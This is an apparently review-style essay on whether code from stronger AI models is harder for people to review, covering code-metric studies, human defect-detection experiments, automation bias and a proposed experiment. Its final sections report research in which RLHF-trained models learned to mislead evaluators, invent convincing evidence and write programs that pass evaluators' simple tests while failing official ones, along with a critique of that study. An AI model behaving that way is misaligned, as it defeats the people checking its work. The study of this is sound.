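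These changes in size and complexity don't follow the pass rate. Opus 4.7 wrote 40% less code than Opus 4.6 and passed as many tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, but its total complexity was only 1% higher. Pass rate and lines of code were strongly correlated among the five models of the 2025 report (0.93), but that relationship has not held among later models. Sonar's write-ups give both figures for ten of them: the seven in the table, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 High, and Opus 4.5, which had a pass rate of 83.6% and wrote 639,465 lines. The correlation among these ten is 0.28, or about −0.1 without Opus 5. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and Sonar did not run them all at the same level of reasoning effort.

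That relationship may have been strong because the five models differed so much. OpenCoder-8B is a small open model that often wrote bare solutions, while Claude Sonnet 4 was near the frontier at the time. Among models that all pass about 80% of the tests, differences in style matter more.

### Bugs per line and bugs per task

SonarQube also counts bugs, meaning code patterns that its rules class as likely to cause failures. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, bugs per million lines fell by 14%, from 672 to 576. The total number doubled, from 263 to 528, because Opus 5 wrote much more code for the same set of tasks. A reviewer would again have about twice as many problems to find.

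The change in complexity per line is a poor predictor of the change in bugs per line. Complexity per line fell from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Bugs per line also fell for Opus 5, but rose 44% for Sol.

The kind of bug changed as well, with both new models making more concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The rate rose from 105 to 205 per million lines between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and from 165 to 352 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These errors cause intermittent failures, and Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar say that code review does not reliably catch them. If so, the new models make more of a kind of mistake that tends to have a high wrong-acceptance rate. The evidence for this is thin, because the rate had been falling over the three previous Opus releases (157, 131 and 105), SonarQube can flag the errors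 it counted, and Sonar did not test whether human reviewers miss them.

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), Sonar's paper on the original five models, concludes that a model's pass rate does not directly correlate with the quality of its code. But its data appear to show correlations in opposite directions, depending on the measure. As the pass rate rose, issues of all kinds per thousand lines fell steadily, from 32.5 for OpenCoder-8B to 19.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Issues per passing task mostly rose, from 1.45 to 2.11, because the better models wrote more code.

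The name "issues per passing task" is also misleading. The published values match the total number of issues in all 4,442 solutions divided by an estimate of how many solutions work. That estimate assumes that the pass rate on the tested tasks applies to the untested ones. The issue count therefore includes issues in solutions that failed their tests and in thousands more that had no tests.

### Simple code that does too little

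Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code Similarity*, compared AI-written code with human-written code. They asked four models to write 500 functions from real smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Each model's versions had an average cyclomatic complexity between 2.5 and 2.6, compared with 3.08 for the human-written functions, so the models' code was simpler by this metric.

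The models' versions were also mostly wrong. Salzano and colleagues ran each version that compiled on the same inputs as the original. Between 21% and 26% of the calls gave the same result, and only 7% to 9% of the contracts matched the original on every input. The researchers think the models' code was often simpler because it left out checks. In one case, the human-written function rejects an amount of zero, rejects an amount that hasn't changed, and updates the prices afterwards. GPT-4o's version does only the first of these. But across the whole sample, the number of such checks did not differ significantly between human and model code in six of eight comparisons, so missing checks probably explain only part of the difference in complexity.

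The researchers then gave the models similar functions from other contracts as examples. DeepSeek-Coder-v2's share of correct calls rose from 22% to 45%, and the average cyclomatic complexity of its code rose from 2.60 to 3.17, slightly above the human level. Gemini 1.5 Flash's code also became more accurate and more complex. The other two models, GPT-4o and CodeLlama, gained less accuracy, and their code became slightly simpler.

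The models Sonar tested may have written longer code for a similar reason. *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* suggests that Claude Sonnet 4's solutions are long because the model tries to add safeguards and error handling. A reviewer could reasonably prefer a long solution with the necessary checks to a short one without them. A missing check can be especially hard to notice because there is no line of code to look at.

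Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, avoid rewarding simple but wrong code by scoring only solutions that pass every test. For each problem, they compare the average complexity of a model's correct solutions, *g*, with that of several human solutions, *h*. If the model's code is simpler, its score is

1 − exp(−(*g* − *h*)² / *h*).

If the model's code is more complex, the score is the same number with a minus sign. If the human average is 5, a model that averages 4 scores about 0.18 and one that averages 6 scores about −0.18.

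Nogueira and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in five programming languages. Correctness fell sharply as the problems got harder, but the gap in code quality between the models and people did not change in the same way. This is some evidence against the idea that models write needlessly convoluted code when problems are hard. The evidence is limited because the models solved fewer of the hard problems, and unsolved problems don't count towards the score. They also excluded unusually complex human solutions, which makes the human code look a little simpler than it was.

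However, *Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) cites a study by Dou and colleagues in which models wrote shorter but more complex code than the reference solutions. Together, these findings don't support a general claim that AI-written code is either simpler or more complex than human code.

### How much comes from the task, the model and the set-up

Some tasks call for complex code whichever model writes it. Ghalandarian and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3 solve the same 85 HumanEval problems in C#. When one model's solution had high cyclomatic complexity, the other models' solutions to the same problem tended to as well. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.69, so each pair shared 40% to 48% of the variation in complexity.

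The researchers conclude that complexity depends mainly on the task and less on the model. The correlations don't quite support this, because a correlation ignores differences between the models' averages. GPT-4's solutions had an average complexity of 5.16, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had an average of 2.47. If every GPT-4 solution had been exactly twice as complex as Claude's, the correlation between them would have been perfect. The task strongly affects which solutions are complex, but the choice of model can still double the average complexity.

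This twofold difference had little to do with capability. All four models passed between 96% and 99% of the checks, and GPT-4, which wrote the most complex code, passed the fewest. The researchers also found almost no correlation (0.075) between correctness and an overall quality score, though a weak correlation was likely because nearly every solution was correct.

The same model can also write quite different code depending on the system around it. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 164 HumanEval problems in six set-ups. In the simplest, the model wrote the code in a single call. The others added calls in which the model acted as an analyst who plans the solution, a tester who criticises the code without running it, or a debugger who runs the code and repairs failures.

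The six set-ups fell into two groups of three. With GPT-4o, the median solution had 5 lines in one group and 8 in the other. Across both models, the group with longer solutions had 33% to 44% higher cyclomatic complexity but was no more accurate. Asked for the largest element of a list, GPT-4o-mini wrote a two-line solution using Python's built-in `max` function in three set-ups. In the other three, it wrote ten lines with type checks, a guard against empty lists and a loop. All six solutions passed. Within each set-up, the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote slightly longer code than GPT-4o, the opposite of what one would expect from Sonar's claim.

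Ashrafi says that adding an analyst makes the code more complex and that adding a debugger to the analyst makes it simpler again. But the debugger only works on code that fails the visible tests, and most of the code passed, so the debugger can't have shortened the median solution from 8 lines to 5. A more likely cause is a difference in how the set-ups prompt the model to write its first draft. If so, a change in prompting can alter code length about as much as a new model release.

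Some evidence from more realistic tasks suggests that style varies separately from skill. The Rails Foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026) benchmark tests coding agents on an application built with Ruby on Rails, a framework for websites. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) analysed 756 runs from it, in which 12 models each attempted 21 tasks three times. Claude Opus 5 wrote the wordiest changes, at 1.65 times the median for the task, and the most comments in the application's code. This agrees with Sonar's finding and comes from a source that, unlike Sonar, doesn't sell a code scanner. Opus 5 also completed the most runs, 58 of 63, compared with 50 for Opus 4.8. But across the 12 models, wordiness and other working habits did not predict success, and each model kept its habits on both easy and hard tasks.

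Kryukov and Petrov noticed that the models failed in different ways, which may matter more to a reviewer than length does. Only a quarter of Claude Fable 5's failed runs had touched the files that needed fixing, while nearly 80% of the GPT-5.6 models' failed runs had found the right files but fixed them incorrectly. A reviewer might spot a change to the wrong file more easily than an incorrect fix in the right file. The sample is small, as Kryukov and Petrov point out, because each model failed only a handful of times.

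### Why length can change without capability

A test suite checks only what code does, so ten unnecessary lines don't lower a solution's score. Training a model mainly to pass tests therefore does little to encourage short code. It may even encourage longer code, because an extra check isn't penalized and occasionally makes the code pass a hidden test. Developers can counteract this by rewarding short code, training on different examples or changing the instructions that come with the model. Any of these could change the length of the model's code without making the model better or worse at solving problems.

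Comments have no effect on whether code works, and their share of the code varies between models. They made up 16.4% of the lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.1% of those from its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. In the Opus series, the share went from 8.2% to 3.8%, then to 6.9% and 10.5%. These changes show no sign of a trend with capability and look more like the result of choices or accidents in training.

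Reasoning effort can complicate the comparison further. In Sonar's evaluation, Opus 5 produced 3.6 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as Opus 4.8, but only 2.3 times as much code. Some of Opus 5's gain in accuracy may come from working longer on each problem. A team can also ask a capable model for shorter code, but Sonar's evaluations don't measure how much that would help.

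### Why exercises say little about large changes

Almost all these results come from small, self-contained programs. The average Opus 5 solution in Sonar's evaluation is about 206 lines long, and its average function has a cognitive complexity of about 1, compared with SonarQube's default warning level of 15. Adding more functions of this size can double the total complexity without making any single function harder to follow. Ghalandarian and colleagues, and Ashrafi, used even smaller problems.

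Each of the 4,442 solutions in the 2025 Sonar study was a single file, so all of them would have had an entropy of zero. Reviewers of a pull request also have to know how the change fits the rest of the project. An agent might write a neat new function that duplicates an existing one or breaks an assumption made in another file, and it would still score well on any metric computed from that function alone.

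Exercises also leave out what happens when an agent keeps changing the same code. A model solves each benchmark problem once, but in a project it builds on earlier work, including its own. If each of twenty successive changes added 5% of unnecessary complexity to a component, the increases would compound and leave it about 2.7 times as complex as it needs to be. A benchmark of single solutions would measure only the 5%, which is small compared with the differences between one release of a model and the next.

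## How many defects human reviewers miss

Code metrics can show that one model's code is longer or more complex than another's, but not how many of its faults a reviewer would find. To measure that, researchers give people code with known faults and count how many each person misses. Most of these experiments use human-written code, so they provide a baseline for comparison. If reviewers miss half the faults in a colleague's code, the same miss rate on a model's code doesn't show that AI makes review harder.

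### Experiments with known defects

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared reading code with running it. Their 74 participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, with an average of ten years' experience. The four small programs contained 34 faults, many of them left over from the programs' original development. Each participant worked on three programs, using a different technique on each. Code readers worked out what each piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. Functional testers ran the program on inputs they chose from the specification. Structural testers chose inputs that would execute every statement.

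The professionals found 16 percentage points more of a program's faults by reading than by testing (averaged over the two kinds of testing), and they found more faults per hour, even though they mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the code had no comments. Reading helped the students less. One group did equally well with reading and functional testing, and the other did equally well with all three techniques. Readers found more interface faults, where code makes a wrong assumption about something outside itself, while functional testers found more faults that send a program down the wrong path. The readers followed a much more systematic method than the informal review that is usual today, so a modern reviewer might well do worse.

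Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired developers to look for planted vulnerabilities in a web application. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, described those developers as relatively ineffective and ran a larger experiment. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change of about 140 lines that let a company's employees manage their vacations. The researchers did not mention security at first.

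Each participant got code with one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by a failure to check input. In the first, a SQL injection, the code puts a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker can add their own command. In the second, the code accepts any quantity, so an employee who "buys" a negative number of vacation days receives money instead of paying it. Both versions also had an ordinary bug in how the code handled an unusual case.

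| Defect | Reviewers | Missed it | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Ordinary bug | 146 | 70 | 48% |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 52 | 79% |

A single human miss rate therefore makes little sense. Reviewers missed the vulnerability to negative numbers more than twice as often as the SQL injection vulnerability, even though the two have the same cause and much the same fix. Braz and colleagues think this is because SQL injection is a textbook attack, while a reviewer has to imagine the attack with a negative number. The participants were volunteers who earned a five-dollar donation to charity, and they may have tried less hard than they would at work.

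A second reviewer catches only some of the defects that the first one misses. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, both would miss the SQL injection about 12% of the time and the unchecked quantity about 62% of the time. The real figures are probably higher, because people are likely to overlook the same flaws.

### Security flaws that reviewers approved at Chromium OS

Participants in an experiment don't know the project, and they usually review one short change. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real reviews at Chromium OS, a large open-source project. They used a case-control design, in which researchers choose cases by their outcome and look back for what differed between them. They searched review comments for keywords and read the matches to find 516 reviews in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They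 then traced later security fixes back to the changes that introduced the defects, and found another 374 reviews in which reviewers had approved a defect.

The data can show which kinds of defect were relatively easy or hard to catch, but not what share reviewers missed. That share can't be calculated as 374 of 890, or 42%, because the two groups came from separate searches and neither includes defects that nobody has discovered yet.

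| Type of defect | Caught | Missed | Missed, as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Concurrency errors (two categories) | 182 | 23 | 11% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 95% |

Reviewers tended to catch defects visible in a few lines of code and miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding much more of the project. Unchecked input was hard to notice, as in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

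The figures for concurrency errors are more encouraging, as Chromium OS reviewers caught 182 of the 205 in the sample. However, Sonar said that code review does not reliably catch these errors, and found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more of them than their predecessors did. The Chromium OS study may also have undercounted the errors that reviewers missed, because concurrency errors are hard to trace and some may still be in the code undetected.

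Paul and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see which features of a review were associated with catching the defect. The most informative feature was the number of directories (folders of code) that the change touched. Each extra directory was associated with 24% lower odds of catching the defect. This could reflect either how spread out the change was or how large it was, because the number of directories was so strongly correlated with the numbers of files and changed lines that the researchers kept only the directory count in the model.

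The odds that reviewers caught a defect were 4.55 times as high if the change was a bug fix, perhaps because they were more alert. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file did better, but those who had done more reviews overall did slightly worse. The researchers suggest this could be due to fatigue, haste or a lack of specialist security skills. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

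### Complexity, size and time

Reviewers at Chromium OS were a little more likely to catch a defect if the file had high cyclomatic complexity, but an experiment found the opposite. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision to the code. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was correct. Greater complexity raised *m*, the rate at which participants accepted incorrect revisions.

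The experiment by Singh and colleagues is better evidence about cause and effect than the Chromium OS data. Chromium OS reviewers may have known which files were complicated and read them more carefully, and the complexity score described the whole file rather than the change. In the comprehension studies that Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled, people took longer over complex code but answered questions about it almost as accurately. The participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment evidently did not fully compensate for complexity. This may be partly because code review platforms let people accept a suggested revision with a single action, which makes it easy to agree without working through the code.

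Reviewers often follow the rule that they should read no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. The usual source is a study of reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. SmartBear counted the defects reviewers reported per line of code, not the share of known defects they found. Reviewers may have reported fewer defects per line in large changes because they missed more, or because large changes had fewer defects per line to begin with. The 400-line limit is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, not a measurement of *m*.

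If this figure is even roughly right, it sharply limits how much code a person can review. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) combines it with a limit of one hour per session and guesses that most people can manage about two sessions a day. At 400 lines per session, that comes to 800 lines a day, or about four solutions of the average length that Opus 5 produced in Sonar's evaluation. Depierre found no research on how long reviewers need to recover between sessions, so the estimate of two sessions could be far too high or too low.

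There is less evidence on whether reviewers catch more defects when they spend more time. Longer reviews at Chromium OS caught more, but Paul and colleagues measured the time from the start of each review to its end, including hours when nobody was reading, so they couldn't tell a careful review from one that sat in a queue.

Reviewers may also miss defects in large changes because they lack information. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines may not know what else depends on them. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which reviewers used a tool that analyses the impact of a change. They worked quickly and found more bugs. The experiment had only 11 participants, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the Chromium OS reviewers' trouble with defects that required wider context.

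### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

Some reviewers miss a flaw because they aren't thinking about that kind of flaw. Braz and colleagues tested this by telling participants, after the first review, that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Of the 80 people who had missed it, 20 then found it. The other 60 still missed it, which suggests that they lacked more than attention. The warning also gave participants more help than reviewers get at work, where nobody can promise that there is something to find.

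Explicitly asking reviewers at the start to concentrate on security may work better. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment by Braz and others in which this instruction greatly increased reviewers' chance of finding security defects. Giving them a security checklist as well did not increase it further.

Reviewers seldom mention security unless instructed to. Yu and colleagues searched 432,585 review comments from four open-source projects and confirmed 614 that identified a security defect, or about one in 700. Their keyword search will have overlooked some such comments. The share of defects that reviewers missed can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many security defects the changes contained.

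### Whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently

Several experiments have tested whether reviewers judge code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. Singh and colleagues labelled each proposed revision as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on which revisions participants accepted, and it did not change the effect of complexity.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI coding tools were in common use, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

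Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the AI label. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex passage of 25 lines, but made a negligible difference for very short passages. It did not change the length of participants' saccades, the jumps between points of focus, which the researchers treat as a sign of how closely someone reads. Many participants said that they had reviewed the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings suggest that they had looked at it for longer in much the same way.

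Some participants also changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. If a model's logic is faulty, the first group will be looking for the wrong kind of mistake. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but did not score whether anyone found them, so their experiment measures effort and can't show whether the extra seconds reduced the miss rate.

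Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier experiment with code that an AI had really written, reported in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They told only some of their 28 student participants where the code came from. Those who were told did better at validating and repairing it, searched harder and tended to have a higher mental workload. This is evidence that telling people code is AI-written can help, at least when they have to fix it themselves. It does not show whether AI-written code is harder to check than human-written code, since both groups worked on code from an AI.

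An author's seniority may influence code reviewers more than whether the author used AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), reviewers rated the same code under different labels. Seniority affected their ratings of both the code and the author's competence, but disclosure of AI use affected neither. The paper contrasts this with an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large technology company, where reviewers did penalise AI use, but only if they had not adopted AI themselves. None of these ratings measure how many faults the reviewers found in the code.

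Reviewers say they are more cautious with AI-authored pull requests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they review AI-authored and human-authored requests. About 44% said they would block an AI-authored request if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-authored one. The eye-tracking results are a reason to doubt that such answers fully match what reviewers do.

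An "AI-generated" label is also a weak substitute for experience with a model. Reviewers who have watched a model get fifty changes right may check the next one less carefully, but participants who only see the label have no such history. These experiments could therefore find that labels have little effect even if a model's strong record makes reviewers careless.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and so check it less. The evidence on AI coding tools comes mostly from people writing code, not reviewing it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises four experiments. In one, Serafini and colleagues gave 76 participants a version of ChatGPT that recommended MD5, an insecure method for scrambling data. Warnings did not overcome their reliance on ChatGPT. In another, by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote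 less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. The other two experiments found only a marginal difference on one task and improved security on another, so AI help doesn't always make people careless.

Automation can also direct reviewers towards some problems and away from others. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews shifted the developers' attention, and the developers found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They also didn't save any time.

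Neither kind of study measures whether people wrongly accept more code because a model wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-authored pull requests as subjects that still need controlled and field studies.

### Spinellis's argument

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that people are at a severe disadvantage when they review AI-written code. He presents no new experiment and gives several reasons drawn from psychology and from how language models work. The evidence for these reasons is uneven.

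Spinellis first argues that AI removes a safeguard. Programmers who change unfamiliar code without AI have to understand it to make progress. With AI, they can submit a change that passes the automated tests without understanding the code, and nothing forces them to notice that they don't understand it. None of the experiments above tests this argument. It is also stronger for the developer who assigned the task to the AI than for a second reviewer, who never had to write the code. But the second reviewer is also worse off if authors no longer understand the changes they submit.

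The next reason is that people judge their own understanding badly. Spinellis cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overestimate it, and the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they can explain a device such as a sewing machine until they have to try. Some direct evidence for code comes from the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, in which nearly three in ten claims to understand a method were mistaken. But most of the participants were students, and they were reading human-written code. Basili and Selby found that code readers estimated the share of faults they had found more accurately than testers did. Spinellis infers that junior programmers are most at risk, which is plausible, but reviewing experience didn't always help in the Chromium OS data.

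Spinellis also argues that AI-written faults look more plausible than human ones. People err in many ways, such as through slips, overload or misread specifications, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice. A language model generates likely sequences of tokens, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. This part of the argument bears most directly on AI, but it is untested. A test would have to compare human and model faults of similar type and size. Training and testing may also explain plausible faults better than token prediction does. If developers train a model to pass tests, and agents run tests before they submit their work, the faults that reach a reviewer will mostly be ones that tests don't catch.

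The last reason is automation bias, which Spinellis divides into accepting wrong suggestions and overlooking what the system left out, such as a test. Researchers have documented it in other fields, and the experiment with MD5 shows something similar in programming. The best direct evidence in code review is the experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which AI labels made no detectable difference.

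### The experiment that would answer the question

None of these experiments varies the capability of the model that wrote the code while measuring what reviewers miss. Nor does any of the eight related studies that Rahman and colleagues compare with their own. No published experiment on code review seems to answer the same-task question directly.

Such an experiment could start with real tasks from several projects and two models, perhaps one from 2024 and one from 2026. Researchers would run each model's patches against the project's usual tests and a stricter hidden set, and have specialists confirm every fault. They would keep only the tasks where both models' patches passed the usual tests but were wrong.

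The researchers would mix these wrong patches with correct ones in the same proportion for each model, so that errors were equally common in both models' patches. Reviewers would not know which model had written a patch, and none would see two patches for the same task. When they rejected a patch, they would have to say what was wrong with it, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong patch over a badly named variable has still missed the defect.

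If reviewers missed more of the stronger model's faults, the next step would be to control for patch length, patch complexity and fault type. If the gap then disappeared, that would suggest a team could make review easier by asking for shorter or simpler code. A remaining gap would support the idea that the stronger model's mistakes are more subtle. A second version of the experiment could let each model make errors at its natural rate and tell reviewers which model wrote each patch. Comparing the two versions would show how much a model's good record and the rarity of its errors add to *m*.

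Detecting a large effect would not require a large sample. Suppose *m* is 0.3 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the stronger one, as in the invented example at the start. By the standard formula, about 40 reviews of wrong patches per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Adding an equal number of reviews of correct patches would bring the total to 160, or 40 people reviewing four patches each. Khojah and colleagues collected 128 reviews in the same way. If the stronger model raised *m* only from 0.3 to 0.4, each model would need about 350 reviews of wrong patches, and the whole experiment would need about 1,400 reviews.

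Both figures are minimums because they were calculated as if every review were independent. The researchers would also need many different patches from each model, since 40 reviews of one unusually deceptive patch would mostly measure how deceptive that patch was.

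## How training changes people's ability to judge model answers

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether further training makes a language model's work harder to check, using short answers instead of pull requests. Each compared how well people judged the model's answers before and after the training. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages can't be expected to match those for current systems. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful because they separate the effect of what the training rewarded from the effect of the model's skill.

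### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers who use this method usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, instead of asking a person to rate every answer. They then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can give a high score to an answer that a person would reject, and people can approve answers that are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether training could raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers correct more often.

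They used two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then chose between two possible answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The models were small versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, with seven billion parameters each.

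For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on this kind of question. The other was more general and learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing these two tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

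In the study, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and none saw the same question twice. They earned more for correct verdicts.

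| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The correctness of the model's answers barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The wrong-acceptance rates come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they are not distorted by a change in which questions it failed. If correctness did not change at all, the rises in approval and error imply that nearly all the additional mistakes in judging programs were wrong acceptances rather than false rejections.

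The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. They spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers had a higher error rate after the model was trained, as did over 70% of the people who judged answers to questions.

### How the trained answers misled people

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing.

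After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's official tests, while the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had higher cyclomatic complexity and fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied more on their own simple tests, the kind that training had taught the model to pass. The trained model also made fewer obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list, which evaluators often looked for first.

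The experiment can't show how much each of these changes contributed. It does show that more complex code and a higher *m* can arise together without any gain in correctness.

### Why the reward, not capability, explains the result

If capability means the share of answers that are correct, the models trained with approval-based rewards were hardly more capable than the initial ones, so greater capability can't explain why people accepted more of their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also trained the same starting models with rewards for actual correctness, which required a program to pass all of the problem's tests instead of only the two easiest. Correctness improved, and the wrong-acceptance rate rose far less than it had with the approval-based rewards. People who judged the programs also became better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

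Later work has weakened the reading-comprehension half of this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so it could reward almost nothing except a persuasive argument. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

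They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and no longer produced reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the intended task better. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

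Wen and colleagues responded that the limited information was intentional, because real judges don't have time to check everything either. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that can't see the passage, but a much weaker one of hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question, since a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. Their results make it doubtful that ordinary training on human feedback has effects this large, but people still accepted more wrong answers from the original trained models. The programming result has held up better, but it also has flaws. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have led the model to write dense code.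 There were also only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar side effect of human feedback in the language that models use. Training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but on one of the paper's benchmarks it also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This suggests that the problem is not unique to Wen and colleagues' set-up, although the figures describe the model's language and not how often people accepted wrong answers.

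### Training for correctness alone

Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to persuade, but it doesn't guarantee that people can follow the solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. As training went on, the model solved more problems, but its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

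The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments across all the models in the paper. People judged the model's solutions more slowly and less accurately as training went on, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

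This seems to conflict with the finding that training on true correctness did much less to mislead people. A likely explanation is that the two rewards depended on different parts of the output. In the programming task, the tests ran the program, so the text that people judged also determined the reward. In the maths task, only the final answer affected the reward, so there was little to keep the written steps readable. The two studies also measured different things. Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, which falls when people reject correct solutions as well as when they accept wrong ones. Part of the decline may therefore come from people rejecting correct solutions because they couldn't follow them in 45 seconds.

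Kirchner and colleagues also trained the same starting model in a way that improved both its accuracy and its legibility, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can check its solutions. Without this second result, the first would support the view that more capable models are harder to check, because the model became more accurate but less legible.

### The prover-verifier game

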